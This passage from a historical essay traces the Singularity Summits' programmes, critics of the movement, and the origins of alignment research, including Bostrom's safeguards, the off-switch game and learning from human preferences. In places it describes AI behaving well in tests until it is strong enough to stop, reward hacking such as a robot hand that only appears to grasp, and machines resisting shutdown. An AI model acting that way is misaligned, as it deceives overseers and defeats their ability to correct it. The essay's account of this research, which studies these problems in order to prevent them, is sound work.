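The question about successors has since become practical. AI already does a growing share of the work of building new AI, and Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a system that could do the rest. Such a system, or the people supervising it, would have to decide whether to trust the next one. MIRI's logicians found a problem for machines that try to settle this by proof. Developers today would instead need a reliable way to find out what a neural network's millions or billions of numbers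 will make it do in a situation nobody has tested.

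## What the summit programmes left out

Critics of AI safety research often complain that it focuses on machines nobody has built and neglects people whom ordinary software already harms. Some trace this focus to the group that ran the Singularity Summits. The talk titles give a rough idea of what the group presented over seven years.

### Counting the talks

MIRI's archive page lists 148 talks, panels and openings. The table counts each one once, under the subject its title suggests. If a title is unclear, the category comes from a transcript or report of the talk, or from the speaker's field if neither was available. The first row includes only entries that present advanced AI or the Singularity as dangerous, or as something people must take care to make good.

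| Subject | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's dangers and how to make it safe | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Building AI and robots | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 27 |
| Brains and brain emulation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Longevity, biology and medicine | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Economics and work | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
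| Politics and law | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Harm that AI was already doing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The Singularity, forecasts and other technology | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 42 |
| Human thinking, science and everything else | 4 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 33 |
| All entries | 15 | 25 | 15 | 31 | 21 | 24 | 17 | 148 |

The programmes gave very little room to the dangers of AI, the institute's main concern. Ten entries, or 7%, were about these dangers or how to avoid them, and the 2008 summit had none. Brains and biology together had 25. A preoccupation with dangerous AI therefore doesn't explain why the programmes left out present-day problems.

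The table's four entries on politics all come from the first two summits. Cory Doctorow spoke in 2006 on whether technology would serve people or control them, and James Hughes, Jamais Cascio and Christine Peterson spoke in 2007. A broader count might add James Miller's "Societal reactions to the Singularity" (2008) and Michael Shermer's "Social Singularity" (2011). No title refers to harm AI was already doing. John Wilbanks's "Your Health, Your Data, Your Choices" (2012) perhaps comes closest, but the table lists it under medicine.

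Classifying talks by title is imprecise, and MIRI's archive page is incomplete, but neither problem changes the picture much. At least seven talks classified under other topics also dealt with the dangers of AI or with making machines behave well, including Omohundro's on self-improving machines and one by Wendell Wallach on giving computers ethical codes. Another five have titles that hint at danger, such as David Brin's "So you want to make gods. Now why would that bother anybody?" Adding all twelve raises the total to 22, or 15%. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, a LessWrong post from 2011, includes a 2010 debate on simulating living systems that MIRI's page lacks.

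MIRI's page lists 116 different people, of whom 13 (11%) were women. That is close to the share in LessWrong's 2011 survey, where 8% of respondents were women. Five of the 18 named speakers at the last summit were women, compared with eight of 103 at the first six. Anna Salamon was the only woman to give any of the ten talks on AI's dangers.

### Hughes on politics

James Hughes, a sociologist, directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank. In his talk *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes 2007), he agreed with the Singularity Institute that AGI was likely and probably very dangerous, but disagreed about who should deal with the danger. He said that people who feared nuclear war had worked for arms control and diplomacy, whereas people who feared AI seemed to expect "three guys in their shorts" in a computer lab to solve the world's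 problems.

Hughes thought this came from a habit of mind that he also saw in religious movements and in himself. Believers in the Singularity would admit that it might be a catastrophe, then say that everyone should proceed at full speed because the AI would be friendly. Hughes doubted that friendliness would last, since a machine could edit its motives. He showed a cartoon of a robot that swears on Wikipedia's entry for "honor" not to kill anyone, then slips away to rewrite the entry. Omohundro argued at the same summit that machines would protect their goals from change. The same machine couldn't do both, but neither prospect is comforting if its initial goals are bad.

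Hughes offered several practical proposals:

- Governments and security companies should watch for dangerous self-directed software, as they already watched for viruses.
- People worried about AI should talk to the officials behind the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 1996 agreement among about 40 countries that restricts trade in weapons and in some software and supercomputers.
- An international AI project could set aside money for ethics and law, as the Human Genome Project had done with 5% of its funds.
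- Anyone who wanted to use very powerful AI should need a licence, as drivers do. Perhaps only governments should own the most powerful systems, and some might have to be banned.

Hughes also talked about the Storm worm, which was doing harm the week of his talk. It had taken over up to two million computers, and its network attacked researchers who tried to study it. Hughes thought such software might never get smarter than a cockroach, but pointed out that cockroaches are "extremely annoying". He had looked for people in computer security who were thinking about future AI and had found very few.

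Hughes saw that his proposed police force for dangerous AI would probably need its own AI, which could be hard to control. He compared the officers to a soldier trying to control an elephant on a battlefield. Developers in 2026 face a version of this problem when they use one model to monitor another.

Much of the list now looks like ordinary AI policy. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, and in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive asked the Senate for a licensing agency. But there is no sign that anybody got these ideas from Hughes. Governments usually turn to export controls and licences when a technology frightens them, and Hughes had borrowed both from existing law. The organisers could have built on his talk by inviting officials or lawyers to later summits, but judging by the titles, they did not.

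Cascio proposed that people develop smarter-than-human AI in the open, according to IEET's *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007). People still disagree about this, because publishing a powerful model keeps a few companies or governments from controlling it but also gives it to anyone who wants to misuse it.

### Brain on jobs

Six of the seven entries on economics were about investment, growth or the economic crisis. The exception was "Robotics and structural unemployment", a 2008 talk by Marshall Brain, founder of the website HowStuffWorks. Brain expected robots to take a large share of jobs (Hughes had quoted his estimate of 50% unemployment by 2050) and wanted governments to plan for it. IEET's *The Implications Of An Increasingly Automated Economy* describes "outrage" among libertarians in the audience. They were content to imagine machines wiping people out, but not putting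 them out of work and forcing governments to redistribute wealth.

That account is partisan. So is the longer one by Hughes (2008), in *Libertopian Doublethink on the Singularity*, but Hughes quotes the objectors at length. One objector thought Brain was repeating the mistakes of the people who introduced Social Security and the 40-hour week. Patri Friedman, a libertarian writer, said comparative advantage trivially refuted some of Brain's claims.

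The principle of comparative advantage is correct. Suppose a robot can cook 20 meals or write 10 reports in an hour, while a person can cook 4 meals or write 1 report. In the time it takes to write one report, the robot could cook two meals and the person could cook four. Both therefore do better if the robot writes and the person cooks, so the person still has useful work to do even though the robot is better at both jobs.

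A person who can still find work may not be able to live on the wage. If anyone can rent another robot for $1 an hour, and a robot cooks 20 meals in that time, the labour for each meal costs 5 cents. A person who cooks four meals an hour can then earn no more than 20 cents an hour. Brain's critics needed to argue that robots would stay scarce or expensive, or that customers would keep preferring people. Hughes added that this audience believed the Singularity would break every rule of history except, apparently, those of the labour market.

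Hughes suggested that if few new jobs appeared after the recession, as had happened after 2001, that would be a clue that automation was replacing workers. American hiring was slow at first, but unemployment fell from 10% in late 2009 to 3.5% ten years later, which was evidence against his view. It is little evidence about the effects of AI that can do most office work, which did not exist in 2019.

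Few people in the summits' circle seem to have pursued the question of how machine intelligence would affect jobs. Martin Ford, who wrote about automation, complained in *Ray Kurzweil on Technology* that Kurzweil never mentioned the economic effects of machine intelligence and seemed unconcerned about unemployment. In *Marshall Brain's Robotic Nation & comments*, a mailing-list contributor remembered being "underwhelmed" by Brain's essays at first, because the coming Singularity would obviously eliminate jobs and there were "bigger things to worry about". The simplest explanation for the gap in the programme may be that people who expected either paradise or extinction in 30 years saw little reason to study unemployment.

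### Mitchell on understanding

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell brought a different kind of scepticism to the last summit. Her title, "AI and the Barrier of Meaning", came from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". Mitchell (2020) later wrote in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* that people actually understand the situations they meet, while even the most advanced AI systems lacked a human-like grasp of the concepts their makers tried to teach them.

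Mitchell's exception was the one most clearly taken up, though mainly by Mitchell herself. She hosted a workshop on the barrier at the Santa Fe Institute for AI scientists, psychologists and biologists. In a 2018 newspaper article, excerpted in Mind Matters' *Machines just don't do meaning* (2018), she used the theme to argue against a forecast by DeepMind's Shane Legg that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s.

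Legg's forecast looks much better now than it did then, since AI has solved mathematical problems that had defeated people for decades. Mitchell could answer that a correct proof does not require human-like understanding. But then a machine can do a great deal without such understanding, and its lack of understanding protects people less than it seemed to. That lack may even add to the danger, because a capable machine that misses the point of an instruction can do serious damage while carrying it out.

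### The TESCREAL critique

More than ten years after the last summit, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made the best-known attack on the summits' intellectual world. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an early transhumanist movement, and cosmists look forward to minds spreading through space. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

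In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They say that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They also say that the movement produces systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that it uses words like "safety" to avoid accountability. Finally, they argue that engineers cannot properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, as they can one built for a defined task.

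In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, Torres writes that the summits "played a critical role in popularizing the idea of superintelligence" and enabled DeepMind to get its first money from Thiel, which helped lead to the present race. The lineage Torres traces is largely accurate. Max More, who founded Extropianism, spoke at the first summit, as did Bostrom, whom Torres considers a founder of longtermism. Goertzel, whom Torres calls the founder of modern cosmism, spoke at most of the summits.

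The causal claims are weaker. DeepMind would probably have found money elsewhere a little later, and a conference with a thousand seats is unlikely to make an idea popular. According to Torres's encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, the ideology became enormously influential in Silicon Valley only from about 2015, three years after the last summit. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, which is also hostile to the industry, dates the revival of interest in AGI to the 2010s, when companies like OpenAI made the term central to their marketing. If the idea of AGI spread because it attracted investors, the beliefs of people at a conference in 2009 matter much less.

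Becker (2025), an astrophysicist, argues more broadly in *More Everything Forever* that Silicon Valley's hopes of escaping death and growing without limit serve the power of a few billionaires. The book begins with Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health and immortality, according to Farrell (2025) in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. In an enthusiastic *Book review*, the political scientist Dave Karpf calls Becker's chapter on Kurzweil the most thorough demolition of Kurzweil's Singularity he has seen. Mitchell supplied a quotation praising the book.

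The chapter on Kurzweil can't settle whether AI is dangerous, however good the chapter is. Refuting Kurzweil's smooth curves doesn't refute Good's intelligence explosion. Omohundro's argument about a chess machine doesn't depend on whether Omohundro, or a billionaire who liked the argument, hoped to live forever.

Other critics ask who should choose the goals of AI research. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to explain what makes a goal worthwhile and who should help choose it. This criticism fairly applies to the summits. People who might lose their jobs to automation, or be monitored with it by governments, rarely spoke there, and a ticket cost several hundred dollars by 2009.

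### Guilt by association

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they seldom notice, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections. But Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths, so a label like “TESCREAL” that covers both men explains little about what either will do. Many effective altruists who worry about AI reject transhumanism.

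This reply seems to work better for the later field than for the summits, whose programmes were full of transhumanist subjects. A researcher who tests language models today may never have thought about cryonics. Torres, however, writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. One reader of the post guessed that the share was 5% to 10% of adults there, though nobody in the exchange had survey data.

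Hughes, who accused the Singularity's believers of religious thinking in 2007, now argues against the acronym TESCREAL. He discussed its faults in Bungacast's podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), whose notes link to "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", an essay he wrote with Eli Sennesh. He had faced an earlier version of the criticism behind the term in *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), a blog post that mocked his attempt to combine transhumanism with left-wing politics.

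Hughes's summit talk gives the charge of eugenics some support, though. He told the audience that "maybe we could purify the humans", by finding the roots of violence and lack of empathy and improving people's moral abilities. He presumably had voluntary treatment in mind, and unlike the old eugenicists he wanted to extend rights such as voting, in his case to machines able to meet the obligations of a democracy. But a critic can fairly ask who would decide which traits count as defects. Hughes was the speaker most interested in democracy, and he also proposed improving people in this way more openly than any other speaker. The charge that such attitudes are widespread among people who build AGI today needs evidence about those people, which talk titles from 2012 don't provide.

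Torres's sharpest moral objection to longtermism is that if trillions of future people count as much as we do, almost any sacrifice of people now alive could seem worthwhile. This objection can also be raised against what Bostrom told the philanthropists at the first summit about tiny reductions in existential risk. Brennan answers that concern for people not yet born is also the main reason to worry about climate change, and that large effective altruist funders divide their money between helping present and future people.

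People who expect dangerous AI within decades also don't need to appeal to trillions of future lives to justify their concern. Salamon's 2009 calculation counted only about 7 billion, roughly the number of people then alive. Brennan therefore thinks the real disagreement is about facts. In his view, people who believe AI might cause extinction in 30 years worry about AI, and those who don't believe this worry about the climate instead. This is mostly right, but people's views of the facts depend partly on the people around them, and the summits mainly gathered people who already took the Singularity seriously.

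### Present harms and later work

The summits neglected harms that computers were already causing. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to wipe nearly a trillion dollars off the value of American shares for a few minutes, but no talk title at that August's summit refers to it. Many of the cases that critics now cite, such as software that wrongly cut off people's benefits or mistranslated asylum claims, became widely known only after 2012, so it would be unfair to blame the organisers for missing them.

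Hughes used a real worm attack to explain a future danger, which suggests that worries about present and future harms were never as separate as either side claims. In 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations. This was a present harm and also much the sort of behaviour that Omohundro had warned about, so the people who took such warnings seriously in 2007 were concerned with a real problem.

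The field has also taken up politics, though not because of the summits. The preface to *Artificial Superintelligence*, a collection of papers, describes AI safety researchers turning towards coordination between developers, partly so that developers could slow down when necessary. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees of the major Western AI companies have asked the American government to help pace AI progress. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes workshops in 2025 on culture, economics and government after AGI. Max Tegmark, who spoke about the future of life at the 2011 summit, was on the programme for the December workshop.

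In 2010 Legg presented a measure of intelligence that did not consider what the intelligence was for. He and Marcus Hutter, another summit speaker, later co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a long DeepMind paper on what may come after AGI. Their co-authors included Iason Gabriel, a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI, and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist.

These examples count against the claim that alignment research inherited the summits' indifference to politics. They are weaker evidence that the field has answered the critics. Slowing down the most advanced AI aims mainly to prevent future catastrophe, and it does nothing for someone who loses a benefit because of a bad program. The field also has not gone as far as Brain and Hughes in addressing what people will live on. Duvenaud, a computer scientist, said after the first workshop that nobody had yet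 proposed an "especially plausible trajectory" in which human interests are respected after AGI.

The engineering objection has fared better than the rest of the TESCREAL critique. Gebru and Torres say that nobody can adequately test a system with no defined purpose. Alignment researchers have much the same worry, since they can't test a general agent in every situation it will meet. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, as Brennan points out, so Torres and Yudkowsky would stop many of the same projects. But Yudkowsky would still like people to build a superintelligence once they know how to make it safe, while Torres does not want the future it is meant to bring.

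Gebru and Torres recommend working on defined tasks, with safety procedures for each, instead of attempting AGI, but this is harder to keep to than it sounds. Predicting the next word of a text is a well-defined task, yet systems trained to do it also learned to write programs, give medical advice and prove theorems. A rule against attempting AGI would not have stopped anyone from starting that work, so it would have needed to specify when developers should stop.

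## Alignment research that began elsewhere

In February 2009, eight months before the New York summit, 19 established AI researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss how their work might affect society. They belonged to a panel that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had set up as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scientific society. Almost none of them had any known connection with the Singularity Institute, so the panel gives some idea of how AI researchers would have treated the danger from AI if the institute had never existed.

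### The panel that reassured

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members. Sebastian Thrun, who had spoken about his driverless car at the 2006 summit at Stanford, is the only one who also appears in *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, which runs to 2011. Wallach and Allen (2009) noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from the machine ethics community attended the meeting. Wallach had spoken about machine ethics at the 2007 summit.

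One of the panel's three groups, led by the computer scientist David McAllester, considered whether people might lose control of AI. Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell, published the panel's findings that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", but they did not explain that rationale. Their report was an interim one, and the final version had not appeared when a book on the singularity reprinted the interim report in 2012.

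Horvitz and Selman contrasted their meeting with the one biologists held at Asilomar in 1975, after a sudden ability to modify genes had led scientists to halt some experiments. AI had no such emergency, and its own researchers found progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from some years later, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them alarmist.

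Fear of a public backlash also gave the panel a motive to reassure people, though it may still have been right to do so. Horvitz told The New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that computer scientists would have had to make a statement sooner or later, "given the rising voice of the technorati", whose ideas he compared to the Rapture. In the same article, Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, warned that scientists who wait too long to engage the public end up with a fight like the one over genetically modified food.

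Slow progress was a fair reason to think there was plenty of time, but it had no bearing on Omohundro's argument about the chess machine, which includes no date. Horvitz and Selman did not mention Omohundro or Yudkowsky. They took their utopian scenario from Kurzweil and their catastrophic ones from novels and films, and they cited a book and forthcoming film called *The Singularity Is Near* as examples of why outsiders felt a sense of urgency. The best-documented link between the panel and the summits is therefore that the panel was partly a reaction against Kurzweil, the summits' most famous speaker. He drew large audiences for the institute, but he may also have made it easier for academics to ignore its more careful arguments.

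The panel's members disagreed more than its report suggested. McAllester, who chaired the group on loss of control, told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that machines would definitely outthink people eventually, and could do so within a couple of decades. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became helpful, and that a computer would later improve itself repeatedly in an "AI chain reaction". People can now converse easily with computers. McAllester told someone who wrote to him about the report that people should not dismiss the possibility of the chain reaction in the next few decades, and that he was trying his very hardest to make it happen.

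Two summit speakers replied in the 2012 reprint. Itamar Arel warned that dismissing such scenarios might be "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vernor Vinge was surprisingly content, and thought the most important way to make things turn out well was better collaboration between people and machines, which the panel had recommended.

Much of the panel's practical advice has held up better than its forecast. It called for methods to check what complex systems might do and for machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. It also warned of malicious software that learns about its victims. Developers now work on all three problems. The panel saw the value of such safety research even though it doubted the catastrophe that the Singularity Institute wanted the research to prevent.

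Selman reported that within five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds about the urgency, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. For decades researchers had written planning and reasoning programs for robots that could not really see or hear, and now they could connect those programs to the world. On this account, AI researchers became worried because of results in their own laboratories, and arguments from the summits had little influence.

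Horvitz persuaded Stanford to host a study of AI that would report every five years for a century. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) included loss of control among about 18 topics and asked what research would help people understand a dangerous superintelligence. He still expected delays in using AI to do more harm than the dangers some people feared, and suggested that studies might calm anxieties by showing that the worst outcomes were infeasible.

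### Oxford and *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, the year before the first summit, with money from the technology writer James Martin. Sandberg (2024), who worked there for nearly all of its existence, tells its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and admits that the account is not unbiased. In the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and mostly studied the ethics of improving human abilities, because grants were available for that. AI became a main subject after 2009, when Bostrom started a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI grew beyond what he had planned.

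The two institutes were close from early on. FHI helped start Overcoming Bias, the blog on which Yudkowsky wrote his essays about bias. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes and wrote a chapter on AI for the book that Bostrom co-edited that year. Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong all spoke at summits, but FHI also held its own meetings. At its first conference on AI, in January 2011, Demis Hassabis gave a talk and Bostrom passed around an early manuscript of what became *Superintelligence*.

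In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom thanks 60 people for extensive discussions. At least 15 of them had spoken at a summit, including Yudkowsky, Salamon, Hassabis, Legg, Chalmers and Tallinn. This overlap is less significant than it sounds, because Sandberg and Armstrong were Bostrom's colleagues and most of the others already worked on the subject, which was why the organisers had invited them. Bostrom also names 11 people, seven of them among the 60, who gave especially detailed comments. Two of the 11, Luke Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman, had worked with the Singularity Institute, and Bostrom's *CV* lists papers he wrote with each of them.

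Bostrom's book clearly draws on the institute's ideas. One section covers "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a Friendly AI should aim at. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) explains that such an AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agree. A figure called "A less anthropomorphic scale?" makes the same point as Yudkowsky's talk at the first summit, that the dullest and brightest people are close together on any wide scale of intelligence. Bostrom also spoke that day, but he could have taken the point from the chapter he edited, where Yudkowsky repeated it.

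Bostrom's *Superintelligence* shows more influence from LessWrong than from the summits. Its bibliography lists at least four posts or comments from the site, including one by Karnofsky from the debate about tool and agent AI, and Bostrom devotes a section to tool AI. The clearest sign of a summit's influence is the book's citation of Chalmers's article on the Singularity, which he wrote because he was invited to speak at a summit.

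Bostrom added a good deal. He separated the speed of an intelligence explosion into two quantities that people can argue about one at a time:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. Suppose the AI does all the work, so that effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a constant rate. These terms let someone who doubts an intelligence explosion say which quantity they disagree about.

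He also divided the possible safeguards into those that shape a machine's goals and those that limit what it can do, for instance by sealing it off, stunting it or setting tripwires that shut it down. Safeguards of the second kind may fail because of what he called the "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer has to. Kurzweil had made a similar point against Chalmers at the 2009 summit, but Bostrom named the idea and worked out that good behaviour in tests is poor evidence about a machine clever enough to understand the tests' purpose.

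Bostrom dropped the word "singularity" on the second page of *Superintelligence* because it had acquired an "aura of techno-utopian connotations". This probably helped the book's reception as much as any new argument did, because academics could now discuss an intelligence explosion without seeming to endorse Kurzweil's dates or a cure for death. *Timeline of AI safety* describes the ten years from 2013 as the period when the field separated from transhumanism. Bostrom, who had long been a transhumanist, contributed to that separation. Not everyone saw much distance between him and the institute, and Goertzel (2015) reviewed Bostrom's fears together with Yudkowsky's.

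The book became a bestseller, and FHI grew to about 40 people. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and FHI closed in April 2024.

### Stuart Russell and the Puerto Rico conference

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. The first edition, published in 1995, had a section on what would happen if the field succeeded, five years before the Singularity Institute was founded. The third edition, which came out a few months after the AAAI panel's report, cites Yudkowsky on Friendly AI and Omohundro's warning that even a chess program might be dangerous. The argument may have reached the textbook through the 2007 summit, where Norvig and Omohundro both spoke. But the textbook cites papers that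 Yudkowsky and Omohundro published in 2008, which Norvig could have read without attending.

Russell never spoke at a summit and was not on the AAAI panel. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes a 2013 talk at a London art gallery in which he called the arrival of superintelligent AI the most likely candidate for the biggest event in humanity's future. That September, he gave the main address at an AI conference that FHI hosted in Oxford.

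Russell was good at persuading other academics because he presented safety as part of doing AI properly. He liked to point out that civil engineers don't treat building bridges that don't fall down as a separate subject. He also had a simple technical diagnosis: the field had learned to build machines that pursue whatever objective people give them, and the more capable such a machine is, the more harm it does if the objective is slightly wrong. Yudkowsky had been saying something close to this for ten years, but Russell had written the book from which his colleagues learned AI. Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes Russell's finding that senior people who had shown no concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously".

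In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico to discuss the risks. Two of the institute's founders, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, were former summit speakers. An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Horvitz and Selman were among the first to sign, six years after reporting that experts were sceptical. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants.

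Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of FHI wrote the research agenda accompanying the letter. It divided the technical work into verification, validity, security and control. Verification concerns whether a system meets its specification, and validity concerns whether the specification was the right one. Security means keeping out intruders, and control concerns whether people can still direct the system once it is running. Researchers could find these questions sensible without believing in a hard takeoff.

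The letter was so broad that its signatures are hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy was unsure how many signatories thought that loss of control deserved research. It reasoned that if they did, people should take the problem more seriously, and that if they had signed without thinking about it, that was also worrying, because the people best placed to examine the risk were not doing so. The second half of this argument is weak, because a signature that counts as a reason for concern whatever the signatory believed is not evidence about the risk. The letter is better evidence that the subject had become respectable, which by itself mattered to young researchers choosing what to work on.

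"The Off-Switch Game" (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, addresses Omohundro's problem of a machine that won't let people switch it off. The paper models a robot that is uncertain about exactly what its owner wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot assigns a plan a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

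- If it goes ahead without asking, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it proposes the plan and leaves the switch alone, an owner who knows what they want will stop the bad plan and allow the good one, so it expects 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, unlike Omohundro's chess machine, which is certain about its goal and so has a reason to disable its own.

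The result depends on the robot's confidence and its owner's reliability. With the numbers above, the robot should defer to any owner who judges correctly more than 60% of the time. If it becomes 95% sure that the plan is good, it should defer only to an owner who is right more than 95% of the time. A robot that is wrongly confident will therefore stop deferring when it needs correction.

This work took an older idea that had been discussed at the 2007 summit and addressed it with tools from economics and machine learning. Credit for the idea was already becoming unclear. In his slides, Selman recommended "Friendly AI by design" and put Russell's name after it, although "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term.

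### Concrete problems

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They asked readers to imagine an office cleaning robot trained by trial and error, and described five ways in which it might cause an accident:

- **Side effects.** It knocks over a vase because going straight across the room is quicker.
- **Reward hacking.** It gets its reward when it sees no mess, so it covers the mess up or closes its eyes.
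- **Scalable oversight.** Its owner can't check every job, so it has to behave well on the basis of occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration.** It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** It learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous on a factory floor.

Researchers could test all of these on existing systems, and none of them requires a superintelligence. The paper cites Bostrom but warns that discussing extreme scenarios can become needlessly speculative. It describes MIRI's work as more philosophical than its own and as having paid little attention to modern machine learning.

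"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly took a different direction from MIRI's research, although at least four of its six authors knew the circle around the institute well. Amodei had argued with Tallinn in 2011, and he and Jacob Steinhardt had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013. Paul Christiano had attended MIRI's first workshop and had a grant from the money that Musk gave after the Puerto Rico conference. Olah had appeared at the last summit. The acknowledgements thank Legg and Norvig, two summit speakers, for detailed comments, and Karnofsky and Beckstead for discussions.

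One of the five problems, reward hacking, does have a clear precursor in the older theory. Omohundro had described it under another name, using the example of a chess machine that raises its count of wins without playing. Machine learning researchers had also encountered the problem independently, because programs that learn by trial and error often find silly ways to score points.

### Learning from people's choices

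The following year Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Legg and Amodei published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". They dealt with tasks that people can recognise but can't easily define. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a simulated robot for doing a graceful backflip, though anyone can look at two attempts and say which is better. Their method has two learning programs, an agent that acts and a reward model that predicts what people will like, and it works as follows:

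1. The agent tries things, more or less at random to begin with.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
3. The reward model gives each clip a score and uses the scores to predict the person's choice. A standard procedure then adjusts the model so that the choice the person really made becomes more likely.
4. The agent learns by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model.
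5. The person compares clips of the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the person picks A. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. If the person picks B, the adjustment lowers A's score and raises B's. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. The model therefore learns which option people like better, but not whether either is good enough.

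The robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but it produced a clumsier flip. The method failed on another task, in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. People rewarded what they saw, so the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping the object.

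OpenAI later applied the method to language models, with people comparing two answers to a question instead of two clips. It added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which made training less likely to produce strange text that the reward model scored highly. In 2022 its researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. ChatGPT, released that November, came out of the same work.

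### Where the method came from

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) cites Bostrom and Russell for the worry that a machine's objectives may not match our values. It cites Riad Akrour and colleagues, French researchers who had trained simple robots from people's preferences in 2012, for its basic approach. Its formula for modelling comparisons goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. The general idea of working out a reward from human behaviour instead of writing it down owes much to a paper that Russell and Andrew Ng published in 2000. In 2009 Peter Stone and his student Brad Knox trained programs with live human feedback. Ng and Stone thus helped to develop tools that others later used to keep AI under control, though both were on the AAAI panel that doubted people would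 lose control of it.

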